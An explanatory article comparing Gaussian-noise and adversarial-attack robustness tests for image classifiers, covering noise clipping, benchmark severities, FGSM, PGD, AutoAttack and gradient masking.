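# Gaussian pixel noise and adversarial perturbations: why they can rank regularisers differently, and how to compare robustness to each

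## Two questions about a classifier: typical damage and worst possible damage

*Exact Spectral Norm Regularization for Neural Networks* (Johansson, Engsner and colleagues, 2022) compares image classifiers trained with several regularisers, which are additions to training meant to make a model generalise better or react less to small changes. The regularisers gave similar results when random noise was added to the test images, but their results differed more when an algorithm computed small changes designed to mislead each model.

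Both experiments measure robustness, a classifier's ability to keep giving the right answer when the image changes slightly. The noise experiment estimates the damage from a typical small change, while the attack estimates the damage from the worst one.

### From pixels to a label

An image classifier is a function, now usually a neural network, that takes an image and returns one label from a fixed list. A computer stores the image as a list of numbers, often between 0 (dark) and 1 (bright), with one number per pixel for a grey image and three per pixel for a colour one. A handwritten digit from MNIST, a standard practice dataset, has 28 by 28 pixels, so it is a list of 784 numbers. A colour photograph from CIFAR-10, another standard dataset, is a list of 3,072. Each list is a point x in a space with one dimension per number, and a slightly different image is a nearby point.

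The network turns x into a vector of scores called logits, one per class. Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016), in *Robustness of classifiers*, write f_k(x) for the score of class k. The predicted label is the class with the largest score. Many networks then apply a softmax, which converts the scores into positive numbers that add up to 1. Softmax preserves the order of the scores, so it never changes the predicted label.

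Suppose a classifier gives a photograph of a cat scores of 4.1 for "cat", 2.6 for "dog" and −1.0 for "truck". The margin is the score of the correct class minus the highest other score, here 1.5. The prediction is correct when the margin is positive and wrong when it is negative. We can't judge robustness from the size of the margin alone, because multiplying every score by ten makes the margin ten times larger without changing any prediction. We also need to know how quickly the margin shrinks as the pixels change.

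The decision boundary is the set of points where the top two classes tie. Fawzi and colleagues define the boundary between classes i and j as the set of all x with f_i(x) − f_j(x) = 0. Boundaries divide the space of images into regions with a single label each. Hoffman, Roberts and Yaida (2019) call these regions decision cells in *Robust Learning with Jacobian Regularization*. The boundary distance of an image is the length of the smallest change that alters its predicted class.

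### What a regulariser adds to training

Training uses a loss, a number that grows as the scores fit the correct labels less well. An algorithm adjusts the network's parameters after each small batch of labelled images to reduce the loss. Nothing in this procedure directly favours boundaries that are far from the training images.

One kind of regulariser adds a penalty to the loss. Weight decay, the oldest common example, penalises the sum of the squared parameters. Hoffman and colleagues penalise the network's sensitivity to its input instead, and minimise

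ordinary loss + (λ/2) × average squared sensitivity over the batch,

where λ sets how much the penalty counts against fitting the labels. In the broad sense of the word, a regulariser can also leave the formula for the loss alone and alter the training images or their labels, for example by adding noise to the images.

### Measuring the size of a change

A norm is a rule for turning a list of numbers into a single size. Take a change to three pixels, δ = (0.03, −0.04, 0). Three norms are in common use:

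| Norm | Rule | Size of δ |
|---|---|---|
| ℓ1 | sum of the absolute entries | 0.07 |
| ℓ2 | Euclidean length, the root of the summed squares | 0.05 |
| ℓ∞ | largest absolute entry | 0.04 |

An attack has a budget, ε, which is the largest change it may make, measured in a stated norm. With ε = 0.045, this δ is within budget for an ℓ∞ attack but not for an ℓ2 attack. The norms differ much more in real images. If all 784 pixels of an MNIST digit change by 0.04, the ℓ∞ norm is 0.04, but the ℓ2 norm is 1.12 and the ℓ1 norm is about 31.

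### The input Jacobian and its two norms

The input Jacobian, J, connects changes in pixels to changes in scores. It is a table of derivatives with one row per class and one column per pixel, and each entry gives the rate at which that class's score rises as that pixel brightens. Hoffman and colleagues obtain it from a Taylor expansion, which replaces the network near x with a linear function. A small change δ then moves the score of class c by approximately

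J_c1 δ_1 + J_c2 δ_2 + …,

with one term per pixel and an error that shrinks like the square of δ.

A toy classifier with two pixels and two classes can illustrate two ways to summarise such a table. Suppose that its Jacobian at some image has the rows (2, 0) and (0, 2). The Frobenius norm is the square root of the sum of the squared entries, which here is √(4 + 4), or about 2.83. The spectral norm is the largest factor by which the matrix can multiply the ℓ2 length of a change. This matrix doubles the length of every change, so its spectral norm is 2.

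Suppose a different classifier has the rows (2, 2) and (0, 0). The Frobenius norm is again 2.83, but the stretching is very uneven. Brightening one pixel and darkening the other by the same amount leaves both scores unchanged. Brightening both equally raises the first score by 2.83 times the length of the change, so the spectral norm is also 2.83.

The Frobenius norm determines the average effect of small Gaussian noise. If each pixel receives independent noise with standard deviation σ, the cross terms between pixels average to zero, so the expected squared shift in the scores is σ² times the sum of the squared entries of J, which is the squared Frobenius norm. With σ = 0.1, both toy classifiers have an expected squared shift of 0.08. *Diagnosing JEPA World Models with Action-Conditioned Predictive Consistency* (2026) applies the same expansion to networks that predict the consequences of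 actions.

The spectral norm governs the largest effect of a small change with a fixed ℓ2 length. For a change of length 0.1, the scores of the first toy classifier shift by 0.2 and those of the second by up to 0.28. *Adversarial Training is a Form of Data-dependent Operator Norm Regularization* (2019) argues from this that a penalty on the Frobenius norm should protect less well against ℓ2 attacks than one on the spectral norm, because the Frobenius norm is only an upper bound on the quantity that an attacker exploits. (The paper glosses the Frobenius norm as the sum of the singular values, the factors by which a matrix stretches along its principal directions. It is actually the root of the sum of their squares, but the bound holds either way.)

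If the two toy classifiers start with the same margin, the second is no less robust to attack than the first under the linear approximation. A label changes when the margin reaches zero, and the margin depends on the difference between two scores. This difference changes by 2δ_1 − 2δ_2 in the first classifier and by 2δ_1 + 2δ_2 in the second. In both, a change of ℓ2 length ε can reduce the margin by at most 2.83ε, so the boundary distance is the same even though the spectral norms differ. The norms of J are useful clues about robustness, but they measure movement in the scores, which may not reflect what happens to the label.

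### The two questions, stated formally

Let y be the correct label of an image x, and let m(x) be its margin. The noise test concerns the probability

P( m(x + η) ≤ 0 ),

where every entry of η is an independent draw from a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation σ. The worst-case test concerns a yes-or-no matter:

does any δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε give m(x + δ) ≤ 0?

*Probabilistic Adversarial Training* (Zhang, Zhao and Khastgir, 2026) uses the same quantity with its sign reversed, and also counts a tie as a failure. In practice, every pixel of the changed image must also stay between 0 and 1. An attack stays in that range as it searches, while a noise test typically clips any value that falls outside it. Averaging each answer over a test set gives an accuracy.

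Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019) give a geometric version of these two questions in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*. They call the set of all points the classifier gets wrong the "error set". Robustness to noise is the probability that a noisy image falls outside this set. Robustness to attack is the probability that a clean image is more than ε away from the nearest point in it. Noise accuracy therefore depends on how much of the space around an image the errors fill, weighted by how likely the noise is to land there, while worst-case accuracy depends only on whether the nearest error is within ε.

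*Characterizing Data Point Vulnerability via Average-Case Robustness* (Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju, 2023) gives an example with two points, A and B. The classifier is right on 99% of the neighbourhood around A but only 1% of the neighbourhood around B. Both points fail the worst-case test because each has at least one error in its neighbourhood, whereas random noise would nearly always leave A's label unchanged and nearly always change B's. Han and colleagues observe that if the noise stays inside the attacker's budget, the worst-case question reduces to whether the probability of a consistent prediction is below one. This restriction matters because Gaussian noise has no maximum size, so a very unlikely draw could reach an error far outside the budget.

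Published definitions of robustness differ in ways that can make comparisons misleading. Han and colleagues check whether the noisy prediction matches the classifier's own prediction on the clean image, so an image can count as robust even if its predicted label is wrong. The probabilities above use the correct label instead. Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, similarly contrast average-case and worst-case performance, but their worst-case formula, read literally, uses a single δ for the whole distribution of images. The usual attack uses a new δ for each image, which is a harder test.

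A tester can also report a distance instead of an accuracy. *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations* (2015) defines robustness to attack as the average size of the smallest change that flips the label. It defines robustness to random noise as the largest radius at which a random point on a sphere around the image still gets the same label with high probability. With these definitions, the tester doesn't have to choose σ or ε in advance, but the noise version still requires a probability threshold.

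The two questions also require different methods. Enough random draws can estimate a probability to any desired precision. Finding the worst change requires a search, which can fail to find a damaging change even when one exists.

### Who needs which answer

Someone who puts a classifier behind a camera mostly needs to know how it handles random noise. Hendrycks and Dietterich note that Gaussian noise can appear in low light, and that a related kind, shot noise, comes from the discrete nature of light. Neither depends on the classifier's weaknesses. If errors occupy only a tiny fraction of the space around an image, sensor noise will rarely produce one, so an operator can reasonably ask how often errors occur instead of whether one exists. Han and colleagues also recommend the average-case measure for debugging, since it separates points like A from points like B.

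A deliberate attacker can search for the small region of inputs that a model misclassifies. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, describes evasion attacks, in which someone modifies an input so that a deployed model misclassifies it. It says researchers study attackers with full knowledge of a model mainly to test the system against worst-case adversaries. Deployed systems do face attackers. In the second half of 2020, the face recognition service ID.me found more than 80,000 attempts to fool its identity checks.

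However, those attempts involved masks, deepfakes and pictures of other people, which are very different from adjusting each pixel by a few hundredths. NIST also cites a study of a commercial phishing detector that found 100 adversarial examples among 4,600 inputs the system had marked as uncertain. The attackers had cropped, masked or blurred their images without using optimisation. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) had already argued in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* that small-perturbation budgets rarely match a real security problem. For example, a pirate streaming a boxing match past a copyright filter can crop the picture visibly because viewers will tolerate it. A worst-case score within a small budget is therefore good evidence of how close errors lie to ordinary images, but much weaker evidence of how well a system will resist fraudsters.

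Some applications call for a standard between typical and worst-case damage. *Probabilistically Robust Learning* (2022) treats the worst-case requirement as overly conservative and proposes that a classifier should withstand most perturbations rather than all of them.

### What it means to rank differently

Two regularisers can tie on one test and differ on the other, as in the 2022 study, or they can swap places from one test to the other. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) report both patterns on CIFAR-10 in *PRBench*, a benchmark of 229 trained models, using uniform noise instead of Gaussian.

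A model trained on noisy images and one trained on adversarial examples, which are images altered by an attack, nearly tie at the smallest noise level. The first keeps 99.1% of its correct predictions on average, and the second keeps 99.6%. Under a 20-step attack, the first scores 0.05% and the second 49.5%. The models seem to tie partly because the smallest noise level is too weak to separate them. At the largest noise level, the first keeps 70.5% and the second 94.9%.

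Weak noise cannot explain a full reversal in ranking, such as the one between AT-PR and TRADES. AT-PR, a training method that aims at robustness to random perturbations, beats TRADES, which penalises differences between predictions on clean and attacked images, at all four noise levels, but loses to it under all four attacks. AT-PR leads by less than one percentage point under noise and trails by three to seven points under attack. The table does not report the spread over training runs, so it is unclear whether the small lead under noise would persist after retraining.

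## The Gaussian noise test and what clipping does to it

A lead of less than one percentage point can also depend on how the tester applies the noise. The Gaussian version of the test has five steps:

1. Scale the image so that every pixel value lies between 0 (black) and 1 (full brightness).
2. Add independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to each value.
3. Clip the result, so that anything below 0 becomes 0 and anything above 1 becomes 1.
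4. Apply the normalisation that the network had in training, usually by subtracting a mean and dividing by a standard deviation.
5. Classify the noisy test set and record the accuracy, then repeat with fresh noise and average.

Hoffman and colleagues add noise, clip and normalise, in that order, on MNIST. Johansson and colleagues do the same on KMNIST, a set of handwritten Japanese characters, and FashionMNIST, a set of small greyscale images of clothing.

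The averaging in the last step reduces only the variation that comes from the noise draw. If a model scores about 80% on 10,000 noisy images, its score has a standard deviation of at most 0.4 percentage points across noise draws, and averaging ten draws reduces this to about 0.13. Ford and colleagues use ten trials per point when they plot accuracy under noise for several published defences. Retraining the network also changes the score, often by more, and drawing more noise doesn't measure that variation. Johansson and colleagues train five networks per method and show the spread across them.

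### Stating σ on the pixel scale

A reported σ is hard to interpret without its scale. For MNIST, Hoffman and colleagues normalise by subtracting 0.1307 and dividing by 0.3081, so noise with σ = 0.1 on the 0-to-1 pixel scale has a standard deviation of about 0.32 after normalisation. Adding noise with σ = 0.1 after normalising is a much milder test, equivalent to about 0.03 on the pixel scale. On the 0-to-255 scale of many image files, a pixel-scale σ of 0.1 becomes 25.5.

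The order of the steps also matters for clipping. Normalisation moves black to −0.42 and white to 2.82. Clipping the normalised image to the range from 0 to 1 would turn black into a grey of 0.13 and white into a grey of 0.44 on the original pixel scale, removing most of the contrast before any noise is added.

Variance and standard deviation are also easy to confuse. Hoffman and colleagues call 0.3081 the variance of the training pixels, but values between 0 and 1 with a mean of 0.1307 can't have a variance above 0.114, so it must be the standard deviation. They also call their noise parameter a variance, but the formula beside it squares the parameter, which makes it a standard deviation. A reader who took a parameter of 0.1 as the variance would add noise with a standard deviation of 0.32 instead of 0.1.

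Even on the right scale, σ describes the change to one pixel value, not to the whole image. The noise is a vector with d entries, and its squared ℓ2 length averages σ²d. When d is large, unusually big and small entries nearly balance out, so almost every noise pattern has a length close to σ√d. At σ = 0.1 this is 2.8 for the 784 pixels of an MNIST digit and 5.5 for the 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 photograph, with a standard deviation of about 0.07 in both cases. A colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values, and the same σ gives a typical length of 39. These lengths are not comparable with an attack's ℓ2 budget, because the direction of an attack is chosen deliberately, while the direction of the noise is random.

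### What happens to a black pixel

All of this describes the noise before clipping. Take a pixel with value exactly 0. Half of the draws are negative, and clipping returns the pixel to 0. The other half are positive and survive. A normal draw has an average size of σ√(2/π), or about 0.80σ, if we ignore its sign. Only half of the draws now contribute, so the average change is

mean shift = σ/√(2π) ≈ 0.40σ.

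The squared change would average σ² without clipping. Removing the negative draws halves that, and subtracting the square of the mean gives

variance = σ²/2 − σ²/(2π) ≈ 0.34σ².

The noise on a black pixel therefore has a standard deviation of 0.58σ instead of the specified σ, and it no longer averages to zero. Clipping also shortens the noise vector. On an entirely black MNIST-sized image at σ = 0.1, its typical length falls from 2.8 to 2.0.

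Azzari, Borges and Foi (2018), in *Modeling and Estimation of Signal-Dependent and Correlated Noise*, give formulas for any pixel brightness, following Foi's *Clipped noisy images* (2009). Let y be the original value and μ = y/σ its distance from black in units of σ. If the ceiling at 1 is too far away to matter, the mean after clipping is

σ × (μΦ(μ) + φ(μ)),

where φ is the height of the standard bell curve at μ and Φ is the share of the curve below μ. Setting μ = 0 recovers the 0.40σ above. The effect fades quickly as the pixel gets brighter:

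| Original pixel value | Mean shift | Variance after clipping |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | +0.40σ | 0.34σ² |
| σ | +0.08σ | 0.75σ² |
| 2σ | +0.01σ | 0.96σ² |

Clipping darkens white pixels by 0.40σ on average and brightens black pixels by the same amount. A mid-grey pixel at σ = 0.1 is five standard deviations from either limit, so clipping changes fewer than one draw in a million. With very strong noise, at σ = 0.38, it changes about 19% of mid-grey draws. The mean stays at 0.5 because the effects at the two limits cancel, but the variance drops to about 0.70σ².

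On a mostly black image, then, the test raises the average brightness as well as adding grain. At σ = 0.2, the background rises from 0 to an average brightness of 0.08, although half of its pixels stay black, and fully white strokes fall from 1 to an average of 0.92. The average contrast between stroke and background shrinks from 1 to 0.84.

Real cameras clip too, but they tend to produce much less of this veil. Azzari and colleagues photographed the same scene thirty times with a phone sensor and found that bright areas were noisier than dark ones. Their fitted model for one of these images gives a noise standard deviation of about 0.008 at black and 0.066 at white. Under this model, clipping would raise a black pixel by only 0.003, whereas a test with σ = 0.066 everywhere would raise it by 0.026. The standard test's constant σ is easier to defend in low light. Azzari and colleagues explain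 that thermal noise in the sensor can dominate there, and this noise doesn't depend on the scene's brightness.

### How the veil moves a score

Clipping makes black pixels brighter on average, and this matters because small shifts in many pixels can add up. Suppose a classifier's score is linear and puts a weight of 0.04 on each of 600 black pixels. At σ = 0.2, without clipping, each pixel adds independent noise to the score with a standard deviation of 0.04 × 0.2 = 0.008. The standard deviation of the total noise grows with the square root of the number of pixels, so the score varies around its original value with a standard deviation of 0.008 × √600, or about 0.20.

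With clipping, every pixel also rises by 0.08 on average. These shifts are all in the same direction, so their total grows with the number of pixels instead of its square root. The score moves by 600 × 0.04 × 0.08, or about 1.9, while its standard deviation falls to about 0.11.

If this score is the margin and starts at 1.5, as in the earlier cat example, unclipped noise must lower it by more than seven standard deviations to change the label. If the 600 weights are all −0.04, clipped noise lowers the margin to about −0.4, and practically every noisy copy of the image gets the wrong label. If they are all +0.04, clipped noise raises the margin. If half are positive and half negative, the shifts cancel and only the smaller jitter remains.

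For any weights w_i on black pixels, the expected squared movement of the score is

σ² × (0.34 × Σw_i² + 0.16 × (Σw_i)²).

Without clipping, the mean squared change in the score would be σ²Σw_i², which the Frobenius norm of the Jacobian captures. Clipping shrinks that term and adds a second one, which depends on the sum of the weights and therefore on how the score responds when all the black pixels brighten together. Two networks with equal Frobenius norms can get different results if one is more sensitive to this brightening.

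Johansson and colleagues found a near-tie between regularisers under noise, but they clipped their noisy images. Both of their datasets show light shapes on black, so clipping also brightened the images. The near-tie is therefore evidence that the networks coped about equally well with grain and brightening together. It is weaker evidence that they were equally sensitive to zero-mean noise, since an advantage on grain or brightening could have offset a disadvantage on the other.

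How much of a picture clipping affects depends on the dataset. For MNIST, the two normalisation constants are enough to show that most pixels are nearly black. The expression 11x − 10x² is at least 1 for any brightness x between 0.1 and 1, and it is never negative for darker pixels. The constants give it an average of 0.32 over the MNIST training pixels, so at least 68% of them, or about 530 per digit, must be darker than 0.1. That is close to the 600 in the example. A coat in FashionMNIST fills much more of the frame than a digit does and has grey shading, so clipping affects less of the picture. In ordinary colour photographs, most pixels are far enough from both limits that moderate noise still has a mean close to zero after clipping.

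A tester can measure the effect of the brightness change separately by replacing each pixel with its average value after noise and clipping. A black pixel becomes grey with a value of 0.40σ. If a model loses accuracy on these grain-free images, some of its loss under clipped noise comes from the changes in brightness and contrast.

### Noise levels and file formats in the standard benchmarks

Many papers avoid choosing σ by using the ready-made noisy test sets of Hendrycks and Dietterich. ImageNet-C contains altered versions of photographs from ImageNet, a large dataset with 1,000 classes, and CIFAR-10-C and Tiny ImageNet-C do the same for smaller images. Each has five levels of severity. The Python library YAMLE includes a copy of the noise function, which divides the stored values by 255, adds the noise, clips to the range from 0 to 1 and multiplies by 255 again. Its values of σ are:

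| Severity | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10-C (32 × 32 pixels) | 0.04 | 0.06 | 0.08 | 0.09 | 0.10 |
| Tiny ImageNet-C (64 × 64) | 0.04 | 0.08 | 0.12 | 0.15 | 0.18 |
| ImageNet-C (larger images) | 0.08 | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.26 | 0.38 |

"Severity 5" noise is therefore almost four times as strong on ImageNet-C as on CIFAR-10-C, and the weakest ImageNet-C noise is as strong as the middle CIFAR-10-C level. Clipping also matters much more at the highest ImageNet-C severities, where it affects even mid-grey pixels. A paper that reports only an average over severities hides both differences.

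In each CIFAR-10-C file, the first 10,000 images are the test set at severity 1 and the last 10,000 are the same set at severity 5 (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019, *CIFAR-10-C and CIFAR-10-P*). The noise in these files is fixed, so every model is tested on the same noisy images. This makes comparisons fairer, but a tester who wants to average over fresh draws has to generate them.

Generating the noisy images in memory instead of using the released ImageNet-C files can change the result greatly, because the released files are stored as JPEGs, which are compressed and lose some fine detail. Ford and colleagues trained an InceptionV3 network, a standard image classifier, on images with Gaussian noise. At severity 5 it scored 57% when they added the noise in memory and only 10% on the released files, a drop they attribute to compression artefacts. In one of their examples, the network labels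 a noisy picture "space shuttle" with 99% confidence and the compressed version "submarine" with 52%, though people can hardly see the difference between the two.

The compression also distorts the comparison between training methods. Averaged over the five severities, the network trained on noise scored 67.5% on Gaussian noise in memory, against 40.3% for an ordinarily trained one. On the compressed files, the scores were 40.3% and 36.6%. The order stayed the same, but the lead shrank from 27 points to less than 4, probably because the network had learned to handle independent pixel noise, and the noise is no longer independent across pixels after compression. Hendrycks and Dietterich used the JPEG files for their published results, so a new model tested with noise added in memory will look better than it should next to those results. CIFAR-10-C doesn't have this problem because its files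 store the pixel arrays without lossy compression.

### Following the damage as σ grows

Five severities give five points on a curve from no noise to noise that hides the image. In *Robustness of neural networks to random noise perturbations of their inputs*, Levene and Harris (2026) instead raise σ from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.01. At each step, they use repeated noise draws to estimate a bound that the network's error stays below with 95% probability. They then divide this bound by the error on clean inputs, so a value of 2 means the noise may double the error. For classifiers, they measure error with the Brier score, which reflects how far the predicted probabilities are from the correct label and can get worse while accuracy stays the same.

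They fit each set of points with a Gompertz curve, an S-shaped curve that need not be symmetric. They use the fit to find the "knee", where the curve bends most sharply before its steep part. For an MNIST network with noise on every varying pixel, the error doubles at σ = 0.15, the knee is at 0.19 and the curve is steepest at 0.40.

These thresholds don't transfer to the standard test. Levene and Harris multiply σ by each input's standard deviation across the dataset, and their formula has no clipping step. A quantity between 0 and 1 has a standard deviation of at most about 0.5, so their σ of 0.15 corresponds to no more than about 0.08 on the pixel scale. Background pixels that are black in every image, such as those in the corners, get no noise in their test, whereas the standard test would brighten them.

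Their method of ranking curves is less convincing. They rescale every fitted curve to run from 0 to 1 and compute the share of the σ range over which one lies below another. This keeps the shape of each curve but discards the amount of damage. Of their five datasets, a small one on cancer deaths ranks as the most robust and one on heart disease ranks fourth. Yet the error on cancer deaths doubles by σ = 0.05 and, on the fitted curve, reaches more than 90 times its clean value at σ = 1. The error on heart disease never quite doubles. Ranking regularisers by this index could therefore favour a model that noise damages far more.

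The curves themselves are more useful than the index. Levene and Harris compare datasets, with one network for each, but the same plot works for several regularisers on one dataset. If two curves cross, the ranking depends on σ, so when a paper reports a single noise level, the choice of level determines which regulariser ranks higher. Models are hard to compare at either end of the curves. Below the knee, most models have lost very little accuracy, as with the near-tie at the smallest noise level in PRBench. Once the noise has hidden the image, every model is close to guessing, so the differences disappear again.

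## The worst-case test and how it can overstate robustness

Measuring a noise curve takes only random draws and computing time. The worst-case test is harder because it requires finding the most damaging change within the budget, and there are too many possible changes to try them all. Ford and colleagues note that finding the exact answer means solving an NP-hard problem, one with no known fast method, for every test image. Testers therefore use the worst change an attack can find and report the share of images the model still classifies correctly.

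### FGSM: one step along the gradient

An attack keeps the network's parameters fixed and takes the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels. Each entry gives the rate at which the loss rises as one pixel brightens. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, introduced the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which moves every pixel by the whole budget in the direction that raises the loss:

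x_adv = x + ε · sign(∇L(x)).

The sign is +1 for a positive entry, −1 for a negative one and 0 for zero. The size of an entry doesn't matter, because an ℓ∞ budget lets every pixel change by ε at the same time. Clipping then keeps the pixels between 0 and 1.

For a linear classifier with two classes, FGSM finds the worst possible change. Goodfellow and colleagues trained one to tell handwritten 3s from 7s, and FGSM with ε = 0.25 raised its error rate from 1.6% to 99%. Small changes can do this much damage because they all push the score the same way. If 600 mid-grey pixels each have a weight of size 0.04, FGSM with ε = 0.1 moves the score by 600 × 0.04 × 0.1 = 2.4. Gaussian noise with σ = 0.1 typically moves it by about 0.1, because most of the pixels' contributions cancel.

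### PGD: many small steps

In a neural network the gradient changes as the pixels change, so the best direction at the original image may be a poor one further out. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes smaller steps and recomputes the gradient after each. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, write one step as

x_{t+1} = Π( x_t + α · sign(∇L(x_t)) ),

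where α is the step size and Π is the projection back into the budget. A full run looks like this:

1. Start from a random point within the budget around the original image.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss at the current image.
3. Move each pixel by α in the direction of its sign.
4. Project: if a pixel is now more than ε from its original value, return it to that limit.
5. Clip every pixel to the range from 0 to 1.
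6. Repeat steps 2 to 5 a fixed number of times.

A tester can restart the attack from several random points and count the image as misclassified if any run succeeds. For an ℓ2 budget, the attack steps along the gradient instead of its signs, and the projection scales the perturbation down to length ε if it is longer.

Take an image with three pixels, x = (0.50, 0.97, 0.30), and an ℓ∞ budget of 0.10. Suppose that there are two classes and that a change δ gives the margin

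m = 0.09 − 0.7δ₁ − 0.3δ₂ + δ₃ + 10δ₃².

With two classes, the loss rises whenever the margin falls. At the original image, the attack should brighten the first two pixels and darken the third. FGSM gives (0.60, 1.07, 0.20), and clipping changes this to (0.60, 1.00, 0.20). The margin falls to 0.011 but stays positive, so the prediction is still correct.

FGSM fails here because of the squared term. Darkening the third pixel lowers the margin only for the first 0.05, and after that the margin rises again. PGD with α = 0.04 can correct for this. To keep the arithmetic simple, this run starts from the original image:

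| Step | Signs | Image after projection and clipping | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | | (0.50, 0.97, 0.30) | 0.090 |
| 1 | (+, +, −) | (0.54, 1.00, 0.26) | 0.029 |
| 2 | (+, +, −) | (0.58, 1.00, 0.22) | 0.009 |
| 3 | (+, +, +) | (0.60, 1.00, 0.26) | −0.013 |

Step 3 takes the first pixel to 0.62, and the projection returns it to 0.60. The gradient's sign for the third pixel has flipped, so PGD undoes the overshoot in that pixel, and the label changes.

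The worst change within the budget puts the third pixel at 0.25, for a margin of −0.014. PGD never reaches that value in this run because its steps of 0.04 keep moving the pixel between 0.26 and 0.22. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, list the fixed step size as one of PGD's main weaknesses. Too few steps can also leave part of the budget unused. With the settings of Johansson and colleagues, ε = 32/255 and α = 2/255, a pixel needs 16 steps to move from its original value to the limit.

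### Why an attack gives only an upper bound

A noise score is an unbiased estimate: its errors go in both directions, and averaging more draws shrinks them.

If an attack finds a damaging change within the budget, the model fails the test on that image. If it finds none, either no such change exists or the search missed it. The measured accuracy is therefore an upper bound on the true worst-case accuracy, and a weak attack makes the model look more robust than it is.

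Random draws can't replace the search for a worst-case perturbation, because they can easily miss rare failures. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a system that fails one time in a billion, for which a million random trials have less than a 0.1% chance of catching a failure.

Mądry and colleagues attacked one MNIST network in several ways, always with ε = 0.3. They had trained it on adversarial examples:

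| Attack | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 98.8% |
| FGSM | 95.6% |
| PGD, 40 steps | 93.2% |
| PGD, 100 steps | 91.8% |
| PGD, 40 steps, 20 starts | 90.4% |
| PGD, 100 steps, 20 starts | 89.3% |

Since the network is the same throughout, its true worst-case accuracy is at most 89.3%. A tester who stopped at FGSM would have overstated it by at least six points.

Attacks give an upper bound on a network's robust accuracy, and a mathematical proof can give a lower bound. Croce and Hein's attacks reduced the accuracy of an MNIST network trained for provable robustness to 93.96%, and a proof guarantees at least 93.32%, so the true figure lies between the two. Such tight bounds are rare. Carlini and colleagues explain that provable methods often work only on networks designed for them.

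### Gradient masking

Sometimes damaging changes exist but the search misses them because the gradients are useless. This is called gradient masking, and the scale of the scores alone can cause it. The usual training loss, cross-entropy, is minus the logarithm of the softmax probability of the correct class. In the earlier cat example, with scores of 4.1, 2.6 and −1.0, that probability is 81%. Multiplying all the scores by 100 reduces the probability of "dog" to about e^(−150), which is too small for a standard 32-bit number. The computer rounds it to zero, and the gradient of the loss becomes exactly zero. PGD then has no direction to follow, even though the scaling has not moved any decision boundary.

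Croce and Hein found that in a published CIFAR-10 model, nearly every entry of the gradient was zero and PGD barely worked. Dividing the model's scores by a constant, which changes no prediction, made the attack much more effective.

This kind of masking matters when comparing regularisers because many of them affect the size of the scores. A regulariser could therefore appear to improve or reduce robustness to PGD without moving any decision boundary.

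Other kinds of masking come from the design of a defence, a method meant to protect a model from attacks. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, describe three:

- The defence includes a step with no usable derivative, such as rounding the pixels.
- It adds randomness, so that one gradient is a poor guide to the next prediction.
- It chains so many computations that the gradient vanishes or explodes.

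They examined nine defences from the ICLR 2018 conference and found that seven relied on such effects. They broke six of these completely and one partially. When a defence included a step without a derivative, for example, they ran the real step forwards but used a smooth approximation to compute the gradient. For random defences, they averaged the gradient over many draws.

Weight decay and Jacobian penalties leave no rounding or randomness in the finished network, so the scale of its scores is more likely to cause problems. Training can also curve the loss near each image so that the first gradient points in the wrong direction. Carlini and colleagues warn that weak forms of adversarial training do this, and that many defences resist FGSM almost perfectly. A gain under FGSM alone, whether from such training or from label smoothing (softened training labels), is therefore weak evidence of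 robustness.

### Checks for a failed attack

The easiest check is to give PGD more steps and more starts. Carlini and colleagues recommend checking that doubling the number of steps doesn't make the attack stronger. This catches an attack that stopped too early, but more steps don't help if the gradient is exactly zero. Croce and Hein found that with a fixed step size, PGD's loss often levels off well below the maximum, so a plateau doesn't prove that the attack has found the worst case.

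An attack that never uses gradients avoids this problem. *Square Attack* (Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues, 2019) uses random search. For an ℓ∞ budget, it first divides the image into vertical stripes one pixel wide and raises or lowers the pixel values in each by ε. It then picks a random square, shifts each colour channel in it by +ε or −ε from the original values, and keeps the change only if the margin falls. The squares get smaller as the search continues. The attack needs only the network's output scores.

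Carlini and colleagues expect gradient-free attacks to do worse than gradient-based ones because they have less information. If they do better, the gradients are probably masked. However, Square, a gradient-free attack, can miss many adversarial examples when used alone. One CIFAR-10 model in Croce and Hein's study had 71.4% accuracy under Square and 0.3% under their full set of attacks.

That set is AutoAttack, a fixed ensemble that requires no tuning. It contains four attacks:

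1. Auto-PGD on the cross-entropy loss. It starts with a step of 2ε, halves the step when progress stalls, and continues from the best image so far.
2. Auto-PGD on a loss that divides the margin by a gap between scores, aimed at nine wrong classes in turn. In its simplest form, this loss uses the gap between the highest and third-highest scores. For the cat that gives 1.5/5.1, or 0.29, and multiplying the scores by 100 leaves it at 0.29.
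3. FAB, which looks for the smallest change that alters the label.
4. Square, with 5,000 tries per image.

AutoAttack runs four attacks on each image and counts the image as misclassified if any of them succeeds. Croce and Hein ran it on 49 published models that had no random component, and in all but one case they measured a lower accuracy than the original paper had reported. The difference was more than 10 percentage points for 13 models, and more than 30 for 8 of them.

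Their results on CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255 show that a weaker attack can reverse a ranking. One model scored 71.4% under Auto-PGD with cross-entropy but 36.5% under AutoAttack, while another fell only from 61.7% to 59.5%. A third model scored 89.5% under the weaker attack and zero under AutoAttack. The overstatement can be about two points for one model and nearly ninety for another, so it doesn't cancel out when a tester compares them.

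Another check is to raise the budget until the attack must succeed. At ε = 0.5, an attack can turn every image into the same uniform grey. A classifier gives that grey image only one label, so its accuracy can't exceed 10% on a test set with ten equally common classes. Mądry and colleagues use the grey image to question a published accuracy of 70% at ε = 0.7. At ε = 1, the attack can replace any image with any other, so accuracy should fall to zero. If accuracy levels off above zero as ε increases, the attack is failing.

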